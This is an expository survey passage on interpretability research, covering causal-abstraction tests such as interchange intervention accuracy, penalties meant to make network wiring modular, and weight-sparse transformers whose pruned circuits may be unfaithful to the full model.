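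A *parasite feature* combines two directions in this way, one that only distinguishes inputs and one that steers the output. Real models already contain many directions that distinguish inputs by properties irrelevant to the task, so no neuron has to be added. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found parasite features using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

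### Does fixing the alignment in advance solve this?

IIT normally swaps whole groups of units with no translation, so it removes the search that the theorem depends on. The 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues give some indication of how much this matters. Using the units as they were generally gave the lowest IIA of the three kinds of alignment, even though a search had picked the most favourable units.

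Swapping a whole group also blocks the trick with the idle unit, because every unit in the group then gets its value from the same real run. In the extended adder, swapping v and w together gives v = 4 and w = 5, so the output is 8 + 4 = 12 and the false explanation fails the test.

IIT does more than move the complexity from the alignment map into the network, even though the network's layers can learn transformations as complicated as any such map. The network carries out those transformations whenever it runs, so they help to make the explanation true, whereas a complicated alignment map exists only in the researcher's analysis. A sufficiently contrived map can still match an IIT-trained network to a rival algorithm, but the designer's explanation needs no map, which is a good reason to prefer it.

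The objection is therefore much weaker against IIT, but this conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment, because Sutter and colleagues did not test networks trained with IIT. The designer also regains some of the freedom by trying many placements and reporting the best one. This is a minor worry with a handful of placements and fresh test pairs, but trying thousands would amount to a search.

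Fixing the alignment doesn't help with the other problems. The misleading swap of h2 involved a single unit and no translation. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out, IIA uses only the causal model's output after the intervention. Two causal models that give the same outputs under all the tested swaps will always get the same score, however different their intermediate steps.

### Inputs on which the explanation fails

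In the digit task, IIT without typed swaps gave a nearly perfect IIA on the training grids but a very low one on the test grids. The researchers knew in advance which inputs to separate in that task, but often researchers do not. An IIA of 80 per cent, for example, could then mean that the explanation is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for most and useless for the rest.

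*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a way to tell these apart. The method treats each input as a point and connects two points if swaps between them succeed in both directions. If every point in a set is connected to every other, the explanation holds without exception on those inputs. The study looked for the largest such set among 1,000 examples of the sentence task MQNLI.

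Li and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. They discard inputs that the network gets wrong, find a candidate alignment, and draw the graph. Finding the largest fully connected set takes too long, so they search for a large set in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict which unseen inputs belong to that set. A set chosen for its successful swaps will have a high IIA, so only new inputs can show that the boundary is real.

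In the example "(A and B) or C", the procedure separated inputs by whether "A and B" was true. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the explanation needed a variable for "A and B", added one, and repeated the procedure, which then separated out A. Starting with only the output variable, they recovered the whole calculation in two rounds. They also established that the network computes "(A and B) or C" and not the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

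They next tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on questions about a list of ten groups, such as who filled a cup with which drink. The proposed explanation was that the model finds an answer by the position of its group in the list. Only 24 per cent of pairs were connected. The explanation worked for the first three groups and the last one but failed for most of the middle, where researchers need another explanation. Sorting unseen inputs by position alone gave a set with an IIA of 90 per cent, while a classifier using the model's internal features reached 98 per cent.

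A high score within a subset can mislead, as a third test, on Llama-3.1-8B, shows. The researchers looked for a part of the model that represents the language spoken in a city, but the part they found had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent. The procedure then picked out sets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, within which IIA was about 98 per cent. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another leaves the correct answer unchanged, so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that this part of the model does not represent language in general.

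In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) let the explanation vary with the input. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and tested seven causal models at each of its 12 layers. Three of these had a variable for one of the numbers, three for the sum of two, and one for the total. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it held only the total. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers scored best among the partial sums, presumably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. But no partial sum scored perfectly at any of these layers, and the change from layer to layer was gradual.

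They interpret this to mean that at a given layer the network may have added the first two numbers for some inputs but not for others. So they combine several causal models into one that selects which intermediate variable to use for each input. For some inputs, the combined model uses no intermediate variable and computes the answer in one step. On this task and a Boolean logic task, it explained more inputs at every level of IIA than any single causal model.

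A causal model with no intermediate variables can't fail an interchange test, because it makes no claim about the inside of the network. Assigning more inputs to this model raises IIA but leaves less explained. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report IIA together with the number of inputs for which the explanation has some internal structure, and a reader needs both figures to know how much of the network's behaviour the explanation covers.

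## Do penalties that separate a network's wiring also separate its functions?

A penalty on wiring, unlike interchange intervention training, needs no causal model. The designer adds a term to the loss that penalizes connections between groups of units, and training determines what each group does. Designers hope that a group with few outside connections will also have a distinct function, so that researchers can study it separately. But a network can have separate wiring without separate functions, as the blended adder described earlier did. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens.

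### Scoring the wiring

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, score one weight matrix at a time. They divide the units on each side of the matrix into k clusters and compute *clusterability*, the share of squared weight that stays inside a cluster:

C = (sum of w² over connections within clusters) / (sum of w² over all connections).

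Suppose a layer of four units feeds another layer of four, and each of two clusters contains two units from each layer. Eight of the 16 connections stay inside a cluster and eight cross between clusters. If the inside weights are 1 and the crossing weights are 0.5, C is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. With k clusters, random weights would give about 1/k, which is 0.5 here.

An older measure comes from Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treat the whole network as a graph and compute its normalised cut, or *n-cut*:

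n-cut = sum over clusters of (weight of connections leaving the cluster) / (total weight attached to the cluster's units).

The n-cut uses the absolute size of each weight instead of its square, and a lower value means the clusters are more separate. In the example, the connections leaving each cluster add up to 4. Each unit's connections add up to 3, so the total for a cluster's four units is 12, and the n-cut is 4/12 + 4/12 = 2/3. Dividing by the number of clusters gives 1/3, roughly the proportion of connection strength that crosses a boundary. The same matrix therefore looks 80 per cent self-contained on the squared measure but 67 per cent on this one, because squaring reduces the influence of the weaker crossing weights.

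Ordinary networks separate into clusters slightly better than copies with shuffled weights. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on handwritten digits, removed 90 per cent of the weights, and compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. With ten clusters, all ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffled copies. The difference was small. The average n-cut was 7.14 for the networks and 7.40 for the copies, which means that about 71 per cent of connection strength crossed cluster boundaries in the networks and 74 per cent in the copies. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers also had lower n-cuts than nearly all their shuffled copies.

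Golechha and colleagues scored Pythia-70M at 0.60 with two clusters (chance is 0.50) and 0.24 with four (chance is 0.25). The two groups' results are compatible, although they describe them in opposite tones. Ordinary training often produces some modular wiring, but far too little for anyone to remove a cluster and study it alone.

### Three penalties

The n-cut is awkward to train on, because it depends on which unit belongs to which cluster, and that assignment changes in jumps. Filan and colleagues therefore penalise something smoother. Let A be the table of absolute weights between units, and D a diagonal table of the total weight attached to each unit. The matrix

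L = I − D⁻¹A

has one eigenvalue of zero for each disconnected piece of the network, and eigenvalues near zero when pieces are almost disconnected. In the four-by-four example, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 2/3. It would be 1 if the crossing weights were as strong as the others, and it falls to 0 as they vanish. Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss with a weight of 0.1.

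Filan and colleagues tested this on networks with three hidden layers of 64 units, using digit images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. With 12 clusters, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 in unpruned networks and from 7.11 to 5.51 in pruned ones. After pruning, seven of ten penalised networks had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their shuffled copies, compared with four of ten without the penalty. The researchers write that the penalty also improved clusterability relative to shuffling in unpruned networks, but the penalised ones averaged 8.93, higher than the 8.14 of their shuffled copies. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so in unpruned networks the penalty seems to have worked mainly by changing the sizes.

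They also tried a method that needs less computation and intervenes only once. Before training, they randomly assigned hidden units to ten groups, multiplied every weight between groups by 0.6 and every weight within a group by 4.6, and then trained as usual. This did not reduce test accuracy, and it made fully connected networks more clusterable. Neither method had much success with convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time.

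*Brain-inspired modular training*, introduced by Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, does not mention clusters at all. It gives every unit a position in space and charges each connection for its length, as a brain pays for long nerve fibres in energy and volume:

loss = task loss + λ × (sum over connections of d × |w|).

Here d is the horizontal distance between the two units plus the gap between their layers. Biases incur a similar penalty. With a gap of 0.1, the penalty on a connection to the unit directly above is 0.1 times the size of its weight, while the penalty on a connection to a unit at a horizontal distance of 2 is 2.1 times the size of its weight. Without the horizontal distance term, this becomes *L1 regularisation*, a standard method that penalises the absolute size of every weight and so drives many weights towards zero.

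Gradient descent on this loss can get stuck with two units that work together but sit far apart. So every 200 steps or so, the training program picks the units with the largest total weights and swaps each with the unit in its layer that would lower the loss most. Each unit keeps its connections when it moves, so the network's output stays the same.

Golechha and colleagues' penalty is the simplest of the three:

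loss = task loss − λ × (sum of C over the chosen matrices).

The designer fixes the clusters beforehand as equal blocks of neighbouring units. An untrained unit has no function yet, so it hardly matters which block it starts in. Golechha and colleagues used four clusters in most experiments. They give λ as 40 in their text and 20 in their list of settings, but report that results were stable across a range of values. With four clusters, two passes of fine-tuning raised Pythia-70M's score from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around as on a clock) solved the task completely with no weights crossing between clusters in any matrix.

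A layer can have a high C even if its units mix inputs from different clusters. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves its effect on the rest of the network unchanged, but it can change C. Take a layer with two inputs, a and b, in different clusters. One unit, in a's cluster, computes a, and the other, in b's cluster, computes a + b. Two of the three weights stay inside a cluster, so C is 2/3. Shrinking the second unit's incoming weights to 0.1 raises C to 1.01/1.02, or 0.99, although the unit still mixes a and b equally. Filan and colleagues normalise the weights before applying their penalty so that the clusterability it produces is meaningful.

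### Noise as an accidental penalty

Random disturbance during training can also make wiring more modular, even when no modules are specified. The best-studied case is dropout, which switches off units at random. In Filan and colleagues' pruned digit networks with ten clusters, dropout lowered the average n-cut from 7.14 to 6.69, while the n-cut of shuffled copies hardly changed. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange et al. also found that dropout greatly increased modularity and that penalties on weight size had smaller effects.

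Dropout's effect on wiring may not make a network easier to explain. Some researchers have suspected that dropout also encourages backup components. If it does, a network trained with it could have cleaner wiring but less clearly separated functions.

### What the penalties cost

| Penalty | Largest network | Effect on performance | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph cut (Filan and colleagues) | Three layers of 64 units, apart from failed attempts on image networks | Test accuracy 95.7% to 95.9%; with pruning, 93.4% to 89.6% | Eigenvalues at every update |
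| Connection length (Liu and colleagues) | Small digit classifier and two-layer transformer | Digit accuracy 98.5% to 98.0% | About 1.5 times the training memory |
| Clusterability (Golechha and colleagues) | Gemma, about 1 billion parameters | No loss reported on smaller models | One pass over each penalised matrix |

The penalties appear to reduce accuracy only slightly, but most of the tasks are easy. Brain-inspired training kept accuracy at 100 per cent on three toy classification tasks. On four regression tasks, where performance has no ceiling that could hide a decline, error rose by between about 25 per cent and elevenfold, though it stayed small in absolute terms.

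Filan and colleagues used tiny networks because the eigenvalues were slow to compute. They discovered only when the paper was ready to publish that a coding problem had caused much of the delay. Liu and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a laptop processor in two hours or less, and left open whether the method would work at large scale. Only the clusterability penalty has been tried on language models, where it was added during fine-tuning, after ordinary training had formed the model's abilities.

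### Smaller circuits

The most consistent benefit is smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten categories such as ships and deer. For each category, they repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognising it, then counted the remaining parameters. Without the penalty, the remaining circuits had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average. They found a similar pattern on handwritten digits.

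In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) independently tested Liu and colleagues' method and compared it with plain L1 regularisation, which is the most important comparison. Nainani trained a digit classifier in five ways and searched each resulting network for a circuit that detects closed loops (as in 8 but not 3) and another that detects straight lines. The "gap" in the table is the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's, so a smaller gap is better.

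| Training | Gap, loops | Gap, lines | Connections absent from loop circuit | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

Brain-inspired training gave the smallest and most accurate circuits, but an L1 penalty alone produced most of the improvement over ordinary training. On straight lines, the difference in accuracy between brain-inspired and L1 training is well within the margin of error. Nainani presents faster circuit discovery as a main benefit, but it took only about 2 per cent less time than with ordinary training. Swapping units raised training memory by nearly half and made training considerably longer. Nainani trained only one network of each kind, so the reported margins of error reflect the choice of test images but not variation between training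 runs.

On CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues compared their networks only with unpenalised ones, so a plain sparsity penalty might have shrunk the circuits as much.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect simpler networks. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer can grow exponentially with its width n. Leaving out constants, a layer split into k separate blocks has room for about k × e^(n/k) directions instead of e^n, which leaves far less room for superposition. But a layer may not use all the directions it has room for, so a network short of space may just pack each block more tightly. Nainani raises the same worry about brain-inspired training, that it might leave every remaining neuron responding to several unrelated things. The circuits would then be smaller but no easier to read.

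### Clusters without a division of labour

Golechha and colleagues used two ablations to find out what the clusters do. An ON intervention sets every cluster but one to zero, which tests whether the remaining cluster is sufficient. An OFF intervention sets only one cluster to zero, which tests whether that cluster is necessary.

On CIFAR-10, the clusters appeared to specialise. One cluster could recognise deer by itself, and the network could not recognise deer without it. The same was true of another cluster for trucks. Golechha and colleagues report that the network's accuracy was above 95 per cent on every category, presumably on training images, because a network with a single convolutional layer would not normally come close to that on new images.

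These ablations cannot show that the penalty caused the specialisation, because any quarter of an ordinary network's units will probably matter more for some categories than for others. The same ablations are needed on an ordinary network for comparison. Golechha and colleagues compared modular networks with ordinary controls and found no extra task specialisation in the modular ones. In their largest test, on chemistry questions with Gemma, the modular version did worse than the ordinary one.

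This work first appeared as a four-page preprint by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, which reported that clusters learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for CIFAR-10 categories. An early version of the 2025 paper extended this to language models and listed specialised modules among the benefits. The revised version of July 2025 keeps the claim about smaller circuits but drops the one about extra specialisation. Golechha withdrew the 2024 preprint in the same month.

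Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 small with the penalty and another without it, then divided the MLP units of each into four clusters. For each prediction that the intact model got right, they left only one cluster running at a time and counted how many of the four failed. All four failed on about 30 per cent of these predictions in the copy fine-tuned without the penalty, and on about 1 per cent in the copy fine-tuned with it.

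Their main text interprets this as showing that most predictions need only one or two clusters in the modular model, while many need three or four in the ordinary one. Their appendix defines the count differently. A count of one means that one cluster failed alone and that each of the other three succeeded alone. If the appendix is right, the modular model's clusters are largely interchangeable, which is the opposite of specialised. (The attention heads kept running throughout, so the model may also have been able to make some of these predictions with very little help from any cluster.)

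### Tasks that come apart by themselves

Other experiments do find separate functions in separately wired groups, and nearly all of them use tasks that divide naturally. Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two formulas at once, one using only the second and fourth inputs and the other using only the first and third. Brain-inspired training split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each formula.

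Their modular addition network is a harder case. It had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, a task that doesn't suggest separate parts. Training still produced three parallel modules with hardly any links between them until the output. Disabling one module reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the module. Removing one of three reliable voters would change few results, so Liu and colleagues' comparison to majority voting doesn't seem to fit. It seems more likely that each module supplies partial evidence and that the answer is clear only when the network adds all three together. So although the wiring is modular, no module's function can be described without the other two.

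Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and controlled an agent on small grids, where it had to either reach one of two keys or avoid moving obstacles. Soligo et al. replaced the penalty d × |w| with, essentially, log(1 + d × |w|). When d = 1, the original penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. With the logarithm, the penalties are 1.39 and 1.10, so concentrating weight in fewer connections lowers the total.

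The networks developed one module for each axis of movement. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its weights to −50. In one network, this cut up-and-down movements by 95 per cent. In a less heavily penalised network, disabling the two modules cut movements along their axes by 91 and 42 per cent, so when the wiring was less cleanly separated, the functions were too.

Part of this drop may be almost automatic, because a module includes the connections to its own action outputs, and large negative weights there would suppress those actions whatever the module had been computing. A better sign is that, in the obstacle tasks, the agent did not make proportionally more fatal moves when a module was disabled. The rest of the network apparently still steered sensibly along the other axes, which is close to what autonomy requires.

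At the point where modules appeared, the agent's success rate fell by 11.4 per cent in the flat obstacle task, 12.5 per cent in a three-dimensional version and 0.8 per cent in the key task. Training took 17 per cent longer, mostly because of the penalty rather than the swapping. But the finished networks had fewer parameters, by roughly 90 per cent or more.

The sparse wiring also revealed a fault in a network that had learned to play the video game Pong. The network kept strong connections to the opponent's position because the opponent always followed the ball. It would therefore have struggled against an opponent that played differently. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the network, with only a slight loss of performance. Seeing which inputs still had connections was enough to find the fault, without knowing what the modules did.

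### Sparsity without any clusters

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that penalising a network's wiring can separate its functions more clearly. Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute five quantities from the same pair of binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each answer had its own set of outputs. The penalty was ordinary L1 regularisation, which doesn't group units into clusters or depend on the distances between them.

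They tested what each weight did by removing it and measuring the change in each of the five answers. They used these changes to compute a specialisation score, which is high when the important weights each matter for one task and low when they each matter for several. The table gives the median score over 30 training runs.

| Penalty strength | First block of weights | Second block | Third block |
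|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.375 | 0.277 |
| 1 | little change | 0.440 | 0.481 |
| 5 | weakly specialised | intermediate | 0.883 |

Shi and colleagues then kept only the most important weights for one task and set the rest of the profiled weights to zero. The penalised networks still performed the chosen task almost as well as before, but did worse on the others. The unpenalised networks kept only part of their performance even on the chosen task. The team found similar task-specific groups of weights in networks trained on logical rules and on pictures of digits, and in a tiny transformer. An L2 penalty, which penalises the square of each weight and so shrinks weights without removing them, produced much less specialisation than L1. This suggests that the specialisation comes from removing connections, not just from shrinking weights.

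This is convincing evidence about sparsity, but it does not quite test whether modular wiring produces modular function. Shi and colleagues defined their groups by what the weights do, and only then looked at where those weights were. The specialisation also appeared mostly near the outputs, which they had already separated by task. Earlier layers still served several tasks.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, by Béna and Goodman, directly tested whether separating a network's wiring also separates its functions. An early version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), used two densely connected subnetworks that had sparse connections between them and had to communicate to solve the task. The designer controls the number of these sparse connections, so the experiment shows how separate the wiring must be before the functions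 separate too. Béna and Goodman found that structural modularity does not generally guarantee specialisation, except at extreme levels.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is probably about degree. Clusterability is calculated from squared weights, so a score of 0.97 makes the clusters look more separate than they are. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the possible connections cross a boundary. At the 0.97 that Pythia-70M reached, a typical crossing weight would be about a ninth as large as a typical weight inside a cluster. If weights of each kind varied little in size, roughly a quarter of the total connection strength would still cross. Two subnetworks joined by a handful of connections are much more separate than that. In a transformer, information can also pass between clusters through the residual stream, which a penalty on MLP matrices doesn't restrict.

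Whether functions separate also depends on the task. Movement along two axes, or five sums with separate outputs, can be divided among parts that exchange little information. But photographs of trucks and ships share edges, textures and backgrounds, and predicting the next word can draw on grammar, facts and context together. Filan and colleagues found a hint of this effect in ordinary training. They placed two digits side by side and trained some networks to add them (keeping only the last figure of the sum) and others to name a digit that appeared on both sides. The adding networks, which had to process two different digits, were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms.

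Researchers also mean different things by "function". Lange et al. grouped units by the information they receive from upstream and, separately, by their effects downstream, and the two groupings rarely agreed. A cluster might therefore specialise in a kind of input without being responsible for any particular output. Shi and colleagues' measurements and the ON and OFF interventions both tested effects on outputs, so they might miss a cluster that specialised in something like the left half of the picture.

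The penalties also differ in whether they discourage duplication. A clusterability penalty penalises connections between clusters, but not repeating the same computation in each one. If every cluster uses information about whether the subject of a sentence is plural, the solution with the lowest penalty may be for each to compute it separately, and the GPT-2 result looks like this. An L1 or length penalty applies to every weight, so a second copy adds as much to the penalty as the first. This may be why sparsity sharpened specialisation in Shi and colleagues' networks while clusterability did not in Golechha and colleagues'. No experiment has isolated this difference, but one could add an L1 penalty to the clusterability penalty and repeat the ON interventions to test whether fewer clusters can still perform each other's functions.

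## Does removing most of a network's weights make its circuits readable and faithful?

An L1 penalty shrinks weights, and training determines how many reach zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead fixed the number of nonzero weights in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a handful of connections, so a person might be able to trace them all. The designer has to work out what these connections do after training, having specified neither modules nor a causal model beforehand.

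### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, trained to predict the next token of Python code. After every update, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights in a matrix containing 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, they become 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. The program still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a removed weight can return, but only if a single update makes its absolute value larger than that of the smallest weight kept.

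Training starts with a dense model and steadily lowers the permitted number of nonzero weights over the first half of the run. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights where possible, so that fewer neurons stop working. Activations are limited less strictly, with the largest quarter at each point in the network staying nonzero. The model also has a dense table, exempt from these limits, that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

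The method targets superposition. In an ordinary transformer, a concept can be spread over many *channels*, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. Each neuron that reads the concept needs a connection to every one of those channels, so limiting the number of connections discourages this spreading. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the main advantage of weight sparsity is that the interactions are definitely sparse, with none of the interference weights found in an ordinary model.

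### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone. They divided the model into *nodes*, which are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i has a mask parameter τ_i, and the rest of the network receives

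x_i if τ_i > 0, and the average of x_i over the training text otherwise.

The weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the mask parameters to reduce

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. A switch between on and off has no useful gradient, so the optimiser substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. A final search finds the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The researchers ran this procedure 256 times for each combination of model and task, to find settings that worked well.

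Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. They were also necessary for the tasks, since performance collapsed when the researchers disabled a circuit and left everything else running. By contrast, disabling GPT-2's name-movers hardly affected its performance, though the name-movers are only one step in a circuit and the sparse model's circuits run all the way from input to output.

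Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training on more text also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

The 16-fold figure needs careful interpretation because removing weights also removes edges. Ten neurons that each read the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense network, but only about ten if a tenth of the weights survive. Fewer edges are easier to trace, but a lower edge count doesn't show that the computation uses fewer parts. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from an already trained image classifier. The circuits for recognising particular classes then had about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but no fewer nodes.

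### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for `("` and `('`, and the model has to retain which one opened the string.

In the first step, two neurons in the earliest MLP read these tokens. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both. The other is a quote classifier, which is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one.

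One attention head in a later layer performs the second step. An attention head computes a *key* and a *value* at every earlier position and a *query* at the current one. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares. In this head, the quote detector supplies the key, the quote classifier supplies the value, and the query at the last token is a constant positive number.

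In an example with invented numbers, the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94 per cent, of the attention. If the value is +1 at a double opening mark, −1 at a single one, and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs about +0.94 or −0.94. A positive output raises the score of the closing double mark, and a negative output raises the score of the closing single mark.

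This is a complete algorithm in terms of individual weights, which is rare for a language model. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in all, so 32 of them play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues also checked what the nodes do on ordinary training text and found that some, but not all, have the same meaning there.

They interpreted three circuits this way, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day. The other two are less tidy. The circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string uses two attention heads. One copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and the other later looks the value up by name. The circuit's channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network. The third circuit counts nested brackets, and the researchers used it to predict inputs that would fool the model. A later section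 describes this test.

### Why scattered zeros are expensive

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, even though most of their weights are zero and multiplying by zero should take no compute.

The reason is partly hardware. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered, a program can either multiply full blocks that consist mostly of zeros, or pick out the nonzero weights one by one and use the slower units. Gao and colleagues found the second option faster when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero. The chips also have a shortcut for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four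 weights, but it at most doubles the speed.

Training also requires compute and memory that faster multiplication would not save. Choosing which weights to keep requires the gradient of every weight, including the zeros, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. The model also has to start dense. In practice, a training step for a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 takes about as much compute as one for a fully dense model of the same width.

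Other researchers are reducing the computation that some kinds of sparsity require. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes software, written with Nvidia, that rearranges sparse computation to suit the chip. The software exploits sparse activations, meaning that most neurons are inactive for any given word, but it does not solve the problem of scattered weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid sparse training by rewriting a trained model's weights as products of sparse matrices. According to Zhang, this also yields smaller circuits at equal fidelity.

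Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse networks ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they rule out training a frontier model this way. They hope instead to build a series of interpretable models up to the ability of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. That goal is far off, because they could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both the size limit and the amount of compute required as unsolved problems.

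### Circuits that a mask can invent

The mask search looks for a small set of nodes that does the task, but its loss does not require those nodes to do it the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment and found evidence that they often do not.

Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights, and three were sparse, with between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. The sparse models were trained alongside bridges, which translate activations to and from a dense model, but the results made no use of them. (A later paper describes Drori's pair of models as a sparse core with a dense output head, which would be one way to save compute. The post itself describes two separate models, so the pairing makes sparse training no cheaper.)

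Drori mostly reproduced the main result, and counted nodes, which avoids the difficulty with edges. On two pronoun-choice tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested in four ways whether they described the models.

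The first test used a nonsense task in which the "correct" continuation of "when leo went to the woods," was "is", or "when" if the name was female. No model had learned such a rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so finding a circuit for the nonsense task was harder, but not by much. The number of possible circuits helps to explain why the search succeeded, since even a network with only 1,000 nodes contains about 10⁵⁷ different sets of 30.

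Drori also compared attention patterns in the full model and the pruned circuit. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name, as expected if it is fetching the name's gender. The pruned circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. It still works because the only value nodes left are nearly inactive except on names. Someone who studied the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name and miss a crucial part of what the full model does.

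Some nodes also had different meanings in the pruned circuit and the full model. One had negative activations on female names in the circuit but positive activations on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them.

The last test is the most damaging because it compares the circuits' predictions with the full model's. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right continuation is "him", which refers to Leo. Drori pruned on prompts where the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can do well on these either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of such prompts,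 so it could not have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would presumably have prevented this particular error. But a researcher would have to know beforehand which wrong rules to guard against, and wouldn't know this on a less familiar task.

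### Is the fault in the pruning or in the models?

Drori says these results show a flaw in the pruning method and give little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The models might still contain faithful circuits that the pruning missed. But if pruning can assemble a circuit that the model does not use, the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models may partly reflect how easily it can do so in each. Drori notes that researchers still need to check whether sparse models keep their advantage under a better pruning method.

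The search can make a circuit look better than it is by exploiting the final rescaling step, which also accounts for some of the self-repair in ordinary models. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.2 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole running total has size 20. Rescaling the total to size 1 reduces their combined push towards the right answer to 2/20 = 0.1. Now keep one of the ten nodes and disable so much else that the total shrinks to size 1. The push is now 0.2, twice what all ten nodes produced before. When Drori held the rescaling at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits predicted same-gender prompts better in one sparse model but worse in another, so rescaling was not the whole problem.

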